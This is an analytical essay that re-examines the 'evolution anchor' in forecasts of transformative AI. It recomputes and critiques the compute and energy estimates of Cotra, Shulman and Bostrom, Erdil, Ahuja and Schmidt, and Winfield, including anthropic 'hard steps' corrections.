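Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate, within one year, all the nervous systems that evolution tested. They assumed a billion years of evolution and 10^25 neurons, which today's food supply could support only if the average neuron used very little power. The required speed then depends on how closely the computer has to imitate each neuron. The table's figures for computation per neuron are theirs, and we calculated the other two columns by multiplication.

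| Type of simulation | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1–10 | 10^34–10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how ion flows produce an impulse | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many sections, each with its own voltage | 10^9–10^10 | 10^43–10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

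To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer has to run a billion times faster than real time. The least demanding simulation therefore needs 10^25 neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom published a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top of that range follows from their inputs, but the bottom is a thousand times too low and would require simulating each neuron with only a thousandth of a FLOP/s.

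Correcting the error strengthens their argument. They concluded that even another century of Moore's law, the long trend towards faster and cheaper computers, would not be enough to run the simulation. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that pace, a century would add 15 orders of magnitude and just about reach 10^31 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years.

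Shulman and Bostrom's range is also easy to misread because it gives speeds for a one-year run, while most other estimates give totals. Converting the speeds to totals means multiplying by the 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year, which raises the figures by more than seven orders of magnitude. With the low end corrected, the range is 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP. These totals don't depend on the length of the run, since a ten-year run would need a tenth of the speed.

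### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI stands for transformative AI, multiplied three round numbers:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

She estimated the time from the age of the animal kingdom, reasoning that nervous systems should be about as old because virtually all animals have neurons. A database of evolutionary dates put that age at 600 million years, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. Rounding down happens to make up for animals having been scarcer in the past. If nervous systems averaged 55% of today's activity over that period, the total equals 1.0 × 10^16 seconds at today's level.

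Her typical animal was a nematode. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses by the figure she cites, so 10^4 FLOP/s allows a little over one operation per synapse per second. For the number of nematodes, she relied on the website Reducing Suffering, which lists a range of 10^20 to 10^22. She used the middle of that range, which matches Bar-On and colleagues' estimate.

Cotra knew that larger animals contribute substantially to total computation today. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, seven billion people perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, almost as much as her estimate of 10^25 for all nematodes. But humans were rare or absent for nearly all of the period, while tiny animals were probably always numerous, so she assumed that the "average ancestor" was like a nematode. She uses "ancestor" loosely, since almost all of these animals belonged to lineages that did not lead to humans.

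Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure. He also agrees with treating every animal other than nematodes as a rounding error, which seems wrong for two reasons:

- Cotra's rate works out at 33 FLOP/s for each of a nematode's 302 neurons. At that rate, the 5 × 10^23 neurons in all of today's animals would perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP/s, and most of those neurons belong to copepods and other small arthropods.
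- Fish neurons probably do far more than nematode neurons. A human neuron's share of 10^15 FLOP/s is about 12,000 FLOP/s. If cold water cuts that to a seventh for fish, as it roughly does for energy use, 10^22 fish neurons would add another 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP/s. There may be only a tenth as many fish as this assumes, in which case they would add much less.

Including all these animals might triple Cotra's total. That is a small change for an estimate this uncertain, so 10^41 is still a reasonable figure for her method.

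She gave the estimate a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with a range that extended further below 10^41 than above it. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She thought engineers could probably improve on evolution, but she didn't lower the figure for that, partly because the count might have missed something, such as the evolution of the cells that came before true neurons, which it leaves out. For animals with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might also take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

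### What the 10% weight means

The evolution anchor was one of six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using the methods of 2020. Cotra gave each a probability:

| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person's learning up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network somewhat larger than the brain learns from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
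| Genome | The model has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with tasks of around a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all animal nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra thought there was an 80% chance that one of the hypotheses requiring less computation than the evolution hypothesis would work, and about a 90% chance that one of those or the evolution hypothesis itself would. She gave the evolution anchor the 10% difference. That 10% is not the chance that she counted evolution's computation correctly, or the chance that 10^41 FLOP would be enough.

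The remaining 10% covers the case in which all six hypotheses are too low, where she assumes that nobody develops transformative AI this century. The anchor therefore mostly affects how much probability her forecast gives to very distant dates.

### How many FLOP a joule is worth

Cotra took her figure of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain from Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. He found estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible on this basis. He also scaled up from parts of the brain that computers can already partly imitate, such as the retina, but trusted this method less.

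Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. His range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s works out to between about 120 and 1.2 million FLOP/s for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The higher per-neuron figure is the one Shulman and Bostrom give for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

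A brain that does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. The discussion of *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* cites a specification of 624 trillion FLOP/s at 250 watts for the A100, an AI chip from 2020. That is 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, a twentieth of the brain's figure. But if 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the brain gets only 5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, and the chip is five times as efficient. Whether the brain or the 2020 chip is more efficient therefore depends on which value in Carlsmith's range is correct.

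### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that some kinds of computation use. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing or resetting a bit, a single 0 or 1, always releases some heat. The same applies to any step that loses information about its inputs. For example, an AND gate in a computer chip outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 doesn't show which of the other three input combinations produced it.

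The least energy that erasing one bit can release is the Landauer limit:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K (27 °C), the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. In 2012 the physicist Eric Lutz and his colleagues used a laser trap to show that a real system could reach the limit, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule nanomagnetic switch supports fundamental limit of computing*.

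Dividing an energy supply by the Landauer limit gives the maximum number of bits it could erase. Carlsmith used this to calculate an upper bound on the brain's computation. At body temperature (310 K), 20 watts could power at most 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If every FLOP requires at least one erasure, a brain can't do more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed this ceiling, though he didn't consider the argument conclusive. Computers can in principle avoid Landauer's minimum energy use by using reversible steps, which lose no information. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) also notes that Landauer's original formula describes a simple case, which makes it harder to apply to something as complicated as a brain.

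The ceiling is also far above what a brain probably does. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s would use 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, nearly seven million times the Landauer limit. Assuming that nervous systems worked at the limit would therefore overestimate evolution's computation by about that factor.

### From sunlight to a bound on evolution

Ege Erdil used the Landauer limit to estimate an upper bound on the computation evolution could have done, in neurons or elsewhere. His calculation, which Ahuja and Schmidt describe in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, treats the whole Earth as a computer powered by sunlight.

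Erdil started with 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Ahuja and Schmidt call this the balance between the energy Earth receives and the energy it radiates, but that balance is close to zero. The figure matches all the sunlight Earth absorbs, since 1.2 × 10^17 watts for a year comes to 3.8 × 10^24 joules. Erdil divided it by the Landauer limit at 3 K, about the temperature of deep space, which is 3 × 10^-23 joules. That gives about 10^47 erasures a year. He then made four reductions:

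| Reason for the reduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2–3 |
| Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 2 |
| Real physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit | 4–5 |
| Most of the energy did nothing for evolution | 2–3 |
| Total | 10–13 |

Erdil estimated 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years, which corresponds to a total reduction of 11 orders of magnitude. The full range of 10 to 13 orders of magnitude would give between 10^43 and 10^46 FLOP.

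The calculation's assumptions are close to biological figures. The reductions for erasures per FLOP and for real systems imply that each FLOP uses between a million and a hundred million times the Landauer limit, a range that includes the human brain's seven million. The last reduction leaves 0.1–1% of absorbed sunlight, and photosynthesis stores about 0.2% as chemical energy. Erdil's bound is therefore roughly the computation that all photosynthesis could support if all the energy it captured powered brains like ours. We calculate that this would be about 4 × 10^44 FLOP over a billion years.

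Ahuja and Schmidt thought the method counted everything neurons did and significantly more, and considered it a more reliable upper bound than Cotra's estimate. But they weren't sure what else it counted. Neurons clearly process information, but it is less clear whether a decaying plant or a population that loses a gene does.

### Upper bounds based on human efficiency

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower Erdil's bound by replacing the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a person. One version divides the brain's power by its FLOP/s, and the other uses the energy in a person's food, so it counts the power of the whole body. Most sunlight never powers any kind of information processing, so the average joule that reaches Earth should produce fewer FLOP than a joule used by a brain or body. Converting all the sunlight at human efficiency should then overestimate evolution's computation. Their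 results, in FLOP, were:

| Method | Upper bound | Best guess | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 6.19 × 10^46 | 6.19 × 10^41 | 6.19 × 10^35 |
| Brain's energy | 6.07 × 10^40 | 8.67 × 10^37 | 1.73 × 10^36 |
| Whole body's energy | 1.67 × 10^40 | 1.79 × 10^37 | 1.79 × 10^35 |

The upper bounds from the brain and body are both slightly below Cotra's 10^41, and Ahuja and Schmidt proposed the lower one, about 2 × 10^40, as a tighter limit. They published the work as an unpolished draft, and these two bounds don't follow from the method they describe. Our own check for the brain runs:

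- 1.2 × 10^17 watts of absorbed sunlight × 3.16 × 10^16 seconds in a billion years = 3.8 × 10^33 joules.
- At 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, that is 1.9 × 10^47 FLOP.

The published bound is about three million times lower. Neither the report nor the overview sheet of its spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, gives a reduction that would explain the difference. The overview sheet divides the available energy by the energy needed per FLOP, and the numerical inputs are on separate sheets.

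Ahuja and Schmidt probably applied a millionfold discount, perhaps for the share of sunlight that powers information processing. The sunlight reaching Earth is 1.734 × 10^17 watts, and 70% of that is 1.214 × 10^17 watts. Multiplying this by Cotra's 10^16 seconds and by 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule gives 6.07 × 10^46 FLOP, exactly a million times the published bound. The whole-body figure is also exactly a million times too low if the person eats 1,500 kilocalories a day.

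If so, the discount is too large for an upper bound. A millionth of absorbed sunlight is 0.12 TW, less than the 0.16 TW that human brains alone use today. Wild animals' nervous systems have used about 0.5 TW on average over their history. The bound is based on 1.2 × 10^27 joules, about an eighth of the direct estimate of 10^28. The bound could still hold if the average nervous system performed less than an eighth as many FLOP per joule as the human brain, but Ahuja and Schmidt present human efficiency as the cautious assumption.

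The same problem is worse for their best guess for the brain method. At the brain's efficiency, 8.67 × 10^37 FLOP takes 1.7 × 10^24 joules, which is less energy than Earth absorbs from sunlight in half a year and nearly 6,000 times less than the direct estimate.

The ceiling set by the food supply, 1.7 × 10^29 joules over 600 million years, is easier to justify. At 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, that would be 8.5 × 10^42 FLOP, which is 85 times Cotra's anchor and so doesn't tighten her estimate. The ceiling would be higher still if brains do more than 10^15 FLOP/s.

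### Working backwards from the anchor

At the same 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP takes 2 × 10^27 joules. This is a fifth of the direct estimate of 10^28 joules and within its probable range of 10^27 to 3 × 10^28. Cotra used no data on energy, plant growth or respiration, so the agreement looks like independent support for both estimates.

The agreement doesn't support the number of FLOP, however, because it would look just as good if both estimates of computation were badly wrong by the same factor. Cotra allowed about one FLOP per synapse per second for a nematode, and 10^15 FLOP/s implies between one and ten for each of the 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in a human brain. If each synapse really needed a hundred times more, the anchor would be 10^43 FLOP and the brain would do 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, but the energy would still be 2 × 10^27 joules.

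The comparison does test Cotra's estimate of a nematode's computation relative to a human brain's. She gave a nematode 10^4 FLOP/s and a human brain 10^15, a ratio of one to a hundred billion. Applying that ratio to the human brain's 20 watts gives 2 × 10^-10 watts for a nematode. A soil nematode's body uses about 3.8 × 10^-9 watts, and if its nervous system takes 5% of that, it uses 1.9 × 10^-10 watts, almost the same as the figure from Cotra's ratio.

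This match has a plausible biological explanation. Synapses use a large part of a mammal brain's energy, so two nervous systems might well use energy roughly in proportion to their number of synapses. But if nematodes spend only 1% of their energy on their nervous systems, rather than the 5% taken from vertebrates, Cotra's figures overestimate the energy used by each worm's nervous system by a factor of five.

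Her total is lower than the direct estimate mainly because she counted less activity. 10^21 nematodes at 2 × 10^-10 watts each use 0.2 TW, while the direct estimate assumes that wild animals' nervous systems used an average of 0.5 TW for nearly twice as long.

### Why the FLOP total is less certain

In the other direction, 10^28 joules at the brain's efficiency would provide 5 × 10^41 FLOP, five times the evolution anchor. The table shows how both conversions change with how much computation a human brain is assumed to perform.

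| Human brain (FLOP/s) | FLOP per joule | 10^28 joules in FLOP | 10^41 FLOP in joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^39 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^41 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^43 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^47 | 2 × 10^21 |

The FLOP total varies by a factor of 10,000 across Carlsmith's plausible range alone, while the probable range for energy spans a factor of about 30. The last row uses the level that he gave less than a 10% chance of being too low.

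The uncertainties about energy and computation also differ in kind. Nervous systems used a definite amount of energy, but Carlsmith stressed that his figures don't identify a single amount of computation "equivalent" to a brain. A better program might do the same job with fewer operations. The number needed also depends on which details of a neuron matter to an animal's behaviour, which is why Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the computation needed per neuron differ by ten orders of magnitude.

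The conversion also assumes that other animals get as many FLOP from a joule as humans do. The nematode comparison can't confirm this, because it relies on an assumed rate per synapse. A copepod might compute less per joule if it spends a larger share of its nervous system's energy on keeping cells alive, or more per joule because its connections are short.

Leaving that problem aside, the conversion could be off by two orders of magnitude either way, and the energy by one order downwards or half an order upwards. Combining these errors in quadrature gives a range of about 3 × 10^39 to 6 × 10^43 FLOP. Knowing the energy exactly would narrow the range only to 5 × 10^39 to 5 × 10^43 FLOP.

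## Whether repeating evolution would cost as much

The estimates of 10^28 joules and 10^41 FLOP describe what nervous systems used on one planet where evolution happened to produce human intelligence. Producing it again would take a different amount, and Ahuja and Schmidt point out that critics of the evolution anchor rarely separate what evolution used from what a rerun would need. A rerun could take more energy and computation, because simulated animals need a simulated world and because evolution on Earth may have been lucky. It could also take far less, because natural selection was an inefficient way to search for intelligence.

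The A100 chip of 2020 performs about 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, so by our calculation, running the anchor's 10^41 FLOP on A100s would take 4 × 10^28 joules. That is four times the direct estimate for all nervous systems and equals 74 million years of human energy use at the 2010 rate.

### Paying for a world

Sempere objected that Cotra counted only neurons. Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so anyone who simulates them must also simulate the animal's surroundings, including food and predators. Real animals already had physical surroundings, which added nothing to the energy their nervous systems used.

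Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) raised a similar objection. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, Lin thought a rerun would need an environment like Earth's, simulated bodies to connect brains to it, and as wide a range of possible brain designs as evolution explored. She did not expect the environment to hold up progress, but thought it might take a significant share of the total computation.

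Estimates of the environment's cost range from trivial to hopeless. Ahuja and Schmidt collected these:

| Environment | FLOP/s | Total over 10^16 seconds (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The video game Minecraft | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 |
| A computer model of Earth's atmosphere | 4 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^29 |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^44 | 10^60 |

The first two would be negligible next to 10^41 FLOP, but a Minecraft world serves only a handful of players and the atmosphere model contains no animals. The last figure comes from a forum post, in which *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* allowed one FLOP per second for each atom in 10 billion people and multiplied by a million to cover everything else. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per second per atom is far too low, because atoms affect one another. But nobody has given a good reason why a simulation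 would need to track every atom.

They spent about 20 hours looking for a better figure and gave up. This was partly because an estimate for a smaller world that uses less energy would depend on a guess about how little evolution could have needed, rather than on what evolution did.

A commenter on Sempere's post tried a different approach and asked how good a world one could afford without noticeably raising the total:

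- Cotra's anchor implies 10^25 FLOP/s for neurons. Another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment would raise that by 40%, which hardly matters in an estimate this rough.
- Earth's surface covers 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre gets 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s, or about 10^10.
- A square ten metres on a side gets about 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly what the commenter expected from a high-end graphics card.

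This is a good answer for large animals if a world of video-game quality is enough for them, but a poor one for the animals Cotra counted. Soil nematodes average about three million per square metre of land, which leaves about 3,000 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's body and the soil, water and bacteria it touches. The commenter noticed this problem too. Giving each of 10^21 worms the computing power of a modest graphics card, 10^11 FLOP/s, would bring the total to 10^48 FLOP, ten million times the anchor.

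The commenter proposed leaving the worms out, and an engineer probably could. But the worms are the reason simulating the neurons takes 10^25 FLOP/s. Without them, simulating the environment might well become the largest part of the computation, even if the total stayed below 10^41 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom doubted that a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. They thought testing an animal's competence might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime, and that an artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning instead of quick reflexes or sharp eyesight. They also considered putting robots in the real world, which needs no simulation. But the robots would have to live in real time, so important evolutionary developments might take millions of years.

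Their argument seems right about waste, but it assumes that a simple environment can be rich enough to produce intelligence. Language models give that assumption some support, since they have learned a great deal from text, which a computer can supply using almost no energy.

Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. A faithful simulation of evolution could therefore take more energy than nervous systems used, or even more than all the sunlight that reached Earth.

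### One success, and perhaps many failures

Everyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Because of this selection effect, intelligence may have failed to evolve on a great many other planets without our knowing. The selection effect doesn't change how much energy nervous systems used on Earth, but it could change how much energy an engineer should expect to use before a rerun of evolution succeeds.

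Shulman and Bostrom compared two extreme possibilities. In the first, Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life get there. In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10^1000 produces them. In both cases, every civilisation that evolves will see that evolution produced its ancestors.

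Philosophers disagree about how to reason from such evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some class, such as humans or intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also favour theories on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, ten people come into existence, and if it lands tails, a thousand do, each in a numbered room. Suppose one of them finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms:

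- By self-sampling alone, she should consider heads 100 times as likely as tails. Everybody would be in those rooms after heads, but only 1% of people would be after tails.
- With self-indication added, she should consider heads and tails equally likely. Before she saw her room number, tails was 100 times as likely because it creates 100 times as many people, and the room number cancels that out.

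On the self-indication view, humanity's existence is such strong evidence against Hard Intelligence that someone who began by thinking Hard and Non-hard Intelligence equally likely should end up favouring Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^1000. The view does not favour the easiest kind of evolution, because humans appeared 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and quick, reliable evolution would leave fewer observers on planets that old. But the view is hard to trust because it answers the question with almost no biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that anyone who accepts it and gives even the slightest chance to there being infinitely many observers like us must be certain that there are.

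On the self-sampling view, the fact that humans evolved shows nothing about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because the selection effect guarantees that observers have intelligent ancestors. The evidence has to come from things observers could have failed to find, such as intelligence outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities separately.

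This evidence has gaps. Octopus brains may work in a way that could never scale up to human level, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to other tasks. All these animals also inherited neurons from the same early ancestors, so neurons could have been very unlikely to evolve. The dispute over whether comb jellies evolved neurons separately made almost no difference to the energy total, but it matters here because, if they did, neurons were probably not that hard to evolve.

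### How many lucky steps

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that humans took a large fraction of the Sun's lifetime to appear. He saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If the typical time were much shorter, humans should have appeared earlier, so he concluded that it was probably much longer and that intelligence evolved unusually quickly on Earth. In his model, evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the time available.

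Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the hardest would normally take 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the hard locks each take a similar share of the hour, however hard they are. The time left over also tends to be about as long as the time between opening one hard lock and the next.

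Earth probably has somewhat more than a billion years of habitability left, so there can't have been many hard steps. If humans appeared four-fifths of the way through the habitable period and there were seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished so early. Shulman and Bostrom therefore put the likely number below eight. The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step happened in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated, which suggests that most of the luck was needed for steps other than enlarging an ape's brain.

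Their reasoning has a gap. If the first kind of nervous system to appear took over every suitable habitat, and most kinds could never lead to human intelligence, most planets would fail early and permanently, but the dates of evolutionary events on the successful planets would still look normal.

A more basic objection is that there may have been no hard steps at all. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) examined five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations:

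- Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. Algae and plants descend from cells that captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar 90–140 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and had they lived and died in the distant past, nobody would know.
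- The first lineage to succeed may have blocked the rest. It could have filled the available habitat, or changed the planet so much that the step could not happen again. Humans may have done this to other hominins.

Mills and colleagues also explain the late arrival of humans without appealing to luck. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably hold that much until 420–400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed. Carter had said it was hard to think of a reason for a long delay, and this is a plausible one. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they accept that a planet's starting conditions might be the improbable part.

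If they are right, a rerun would need little or no allowance for failed planets. It could also skip the wait for oxygen to build up, because a programmer can start a simulation with as much as the animals need.

### Putting a number on the luck

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil tried to estimate how much the selection effect should add to the anchor. The obvious method is to divide the computation by the chance of success. Hanson's model of how civilisations spread through space implies roughly one expanding civilisation per 10^20 planets, so this method would add 20 orders of magnitude.

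That is probably too pessimistic. John Schulman, replying to Erdil, pointed out that many separate searches of the same length are much less useful than one long search, because the long search can build on what it has already found. In the hard-steps model, a planet's chance of success grows as T^N, where T is the time available and N is the number of hard steps. With ten steps, doubling the time makes success 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely. To make up for odds of one in 10^20, the search has to run about 10^(20/N) times as long. The table applies Erdil's formula to Cotra's anchor.

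| Hard steps | Extra computation | Anchor becomes (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 |
| 3 | 5 million times | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 times | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 |

Hanson estimates about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil concluded the increase is at most six orders of magnitude. The formula used here leaves out some smaller terms, so for three steps it gives slightly more than six orders of magnitude.

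Fewer hard steps make the correction larger, because each step then accounts for more of the bad luck. Shulman and Bostrom's limit of fewer than eight hard steps therefore counts against the rows of the table with the smallest corrections. Erdil first used ten steps and got a factor of 100, but seven would give about 700.

Erdil also gives a reason to make no correction. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, so if everything that matters for general intelligence appeared in the last ten million years, luck had little to do with it. Most of the proposed hard steps, such as the origin of life and of complex cells, are also steps a programmer would not have to repeat. But this argument works only if none of the hard steps involved the brain. If one of six equally hard steps did, we calculate that repeating that step alone would still take about 2,000 times as long.

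The correction assumes that the figure of one planet in 10^20 is roughly right, and Hanson inferred that figure from a model of civilisations that nobody has observed. Erdil acknowledges that an infinite universe could contain any number of failed planets, which would leave the correction with no upper limit.

### What a designed search could skip

Evolution used a great deal of energy that an engineer could save, since much of its selection had nothing to do with intelligence or even worked against it. Shulman and Bostrom add that in a very dangerous environment, animals die before they can benefit from an improved ability to learn, so even a useful improvement spreads slowly.

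Natural selection also has no record of failed mutations, so the same lethal ones recur generation after generation, and the effects of one mutation aren't used to predict the effects of similar ones. A population can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, whereas a person would notice and try something else. People can also set a series of steadily harder tests, which arise in nature only by accident.

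Survival is a noisy test of intelligence. A clever animal may die in a flood while a duller one lives, so selection needs many animals to pick out a small advantage. Cotra made this point and added that the size of wild populations depends on the food supply, not on how many animals a search needs. A search designed to find intelligence would not include 10^21 nematodes throughout.

Brains and nerves in the human ancestral line used about 6 × 10^19 joules by the corrected version of Winfield's figures, around eight orders of magnitude less than all nervous systems used. Winfield's populations may be a hundred times too small, which would reduce the difference to six orders. This gives some idea of how much energy a search could save by following only the successful lineage. It could not save all of this, because no one can tell in advance which lineage will succeed, but better tests might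 let it drop hopeless lineages early.

Shulman and Bostrom did not try to estimate the saving, writing that for all anyone knows it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Those savings would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16. The last figure is implausible, since a single V100 chip performs 10^16 FLOP in under two minutes. But their own totals went up to 4 × 10^51 FLOP, which a saving of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce to 4 × 10^26, about the compute used in a large training run in 2025.

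The possible savings are therefore larger than Erdil's correction, but much less precise. Marius Hobbhahn, who also thinks evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, responded by cutting the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%, according to Ahuja and Schmidt. This is reasonable, since nobody can measure the saving.

Lin's point about brain designs suggests that repeating evolution could take more energy. A search can only find what its programmers have allowed for, and nobody knows how to define a set of designs that includes the human brain and is still small enough to search. One difficulty is that brains have feedback loops at many levels and rewire themselves during life. A commenter replying to Lin's review thought Lin and Cotra disagreed mostly on intuition, with Lin giving this problem about a 50% chance of being real and Cotra about 10%. The commenter considered even 5% generous.

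### Winfield's price for artificial evolution

Winfield is unusual in having tried to price a rerun in joules. His 2014 paper uses a simple formula:

E = g × p × e

Here g is the number of generations, p is the population size, and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. His example is a robot controller with up to about 100 artificial neurons. Evolving a population of 100 for 1,000 generations on a workstation takes ten hours and about 9,000 kilojoules, or 90 joules for each of the 100,000 robots tested.

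Winfield compared this with a real animal by spreading the 90 joules over the full ten hours, which gives 9 joules an hour, about 2,000 times what a one-milligram organism uses. But each generation lasts only 36 seconds. By our calculation, a robot uses 9,000 joules an hour while it exists, so the ratio is closer to two million.

He then guessed that e for a creature with as many synapses as a human might be 10^10 to 10^12 times as large as for one comparable to a nematode, or 10^9 to 10^11 kilojoules. He thought even this was probably too low, because complicated creatures take longer to test.

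In the article for Robohub, he put e at 10^14 kilojoules, or 0.1 exajoules, and multiplied it by a million to account for generations, populations, other species evolving alongside, and failed runs. This gives his figure of 100,000 exajoules, nearly 200 years of human energy use at the 2010 rate.

Both parts of this calculation are weak. The energy per creature is 1,000 to 100,000 times what the scaling in his paper gives, and his only explanation is longer tests. With the paper's values and the same factor of a million, the total would be 1 to 100 exajoules, less than humanity used in ten weeks of 2010. The factor of a million is very low, as he said. His robots with 100 neurons already needed 100,000 tests.

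Estimating energy from FLOP also gives a much lower figure per creature. Simulating a human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years takes about 10^24 FLOP, which an A100 could do with 4 × 10^11 joules. Winfield's figure is 250,000 times higher. Simulating the environment might account for some of the difference, but it would have to take far more energy than simulating the brain.

Even so, Winfield's estimate of 100,000 exajoules (10^23 joules) is one hundred-thousandth of the energy that nervous systems have used since they first appeared. He meant to show that artificial evolution would take far too much energy to be practical, but his estimate assumes that engineers would use far less than nature did.

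### What AI progress shows about the anchor

Without trying to rerun evolution, developers have trained models that do much of what human intelligence does, so there is now some evidence for testing whether the anchor is an upper bound. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Dror Poleg's chart in *Frontier training compute* follows the largest run in Epoch AI's database up to August 2026 and shows that growth is still exponential, though estimates for recent models are uncertain.

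If the fivefold rate has held since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, we extrapolate that the largest runs at the end of 2026 use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is a little more than 13 orders of magnitude below the anchor.

AI models can already do long and difficult work. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He writes that models can do most tasks that take people seconds, are making progress on tasks that take hours, and are close to doing tasks that take a day.

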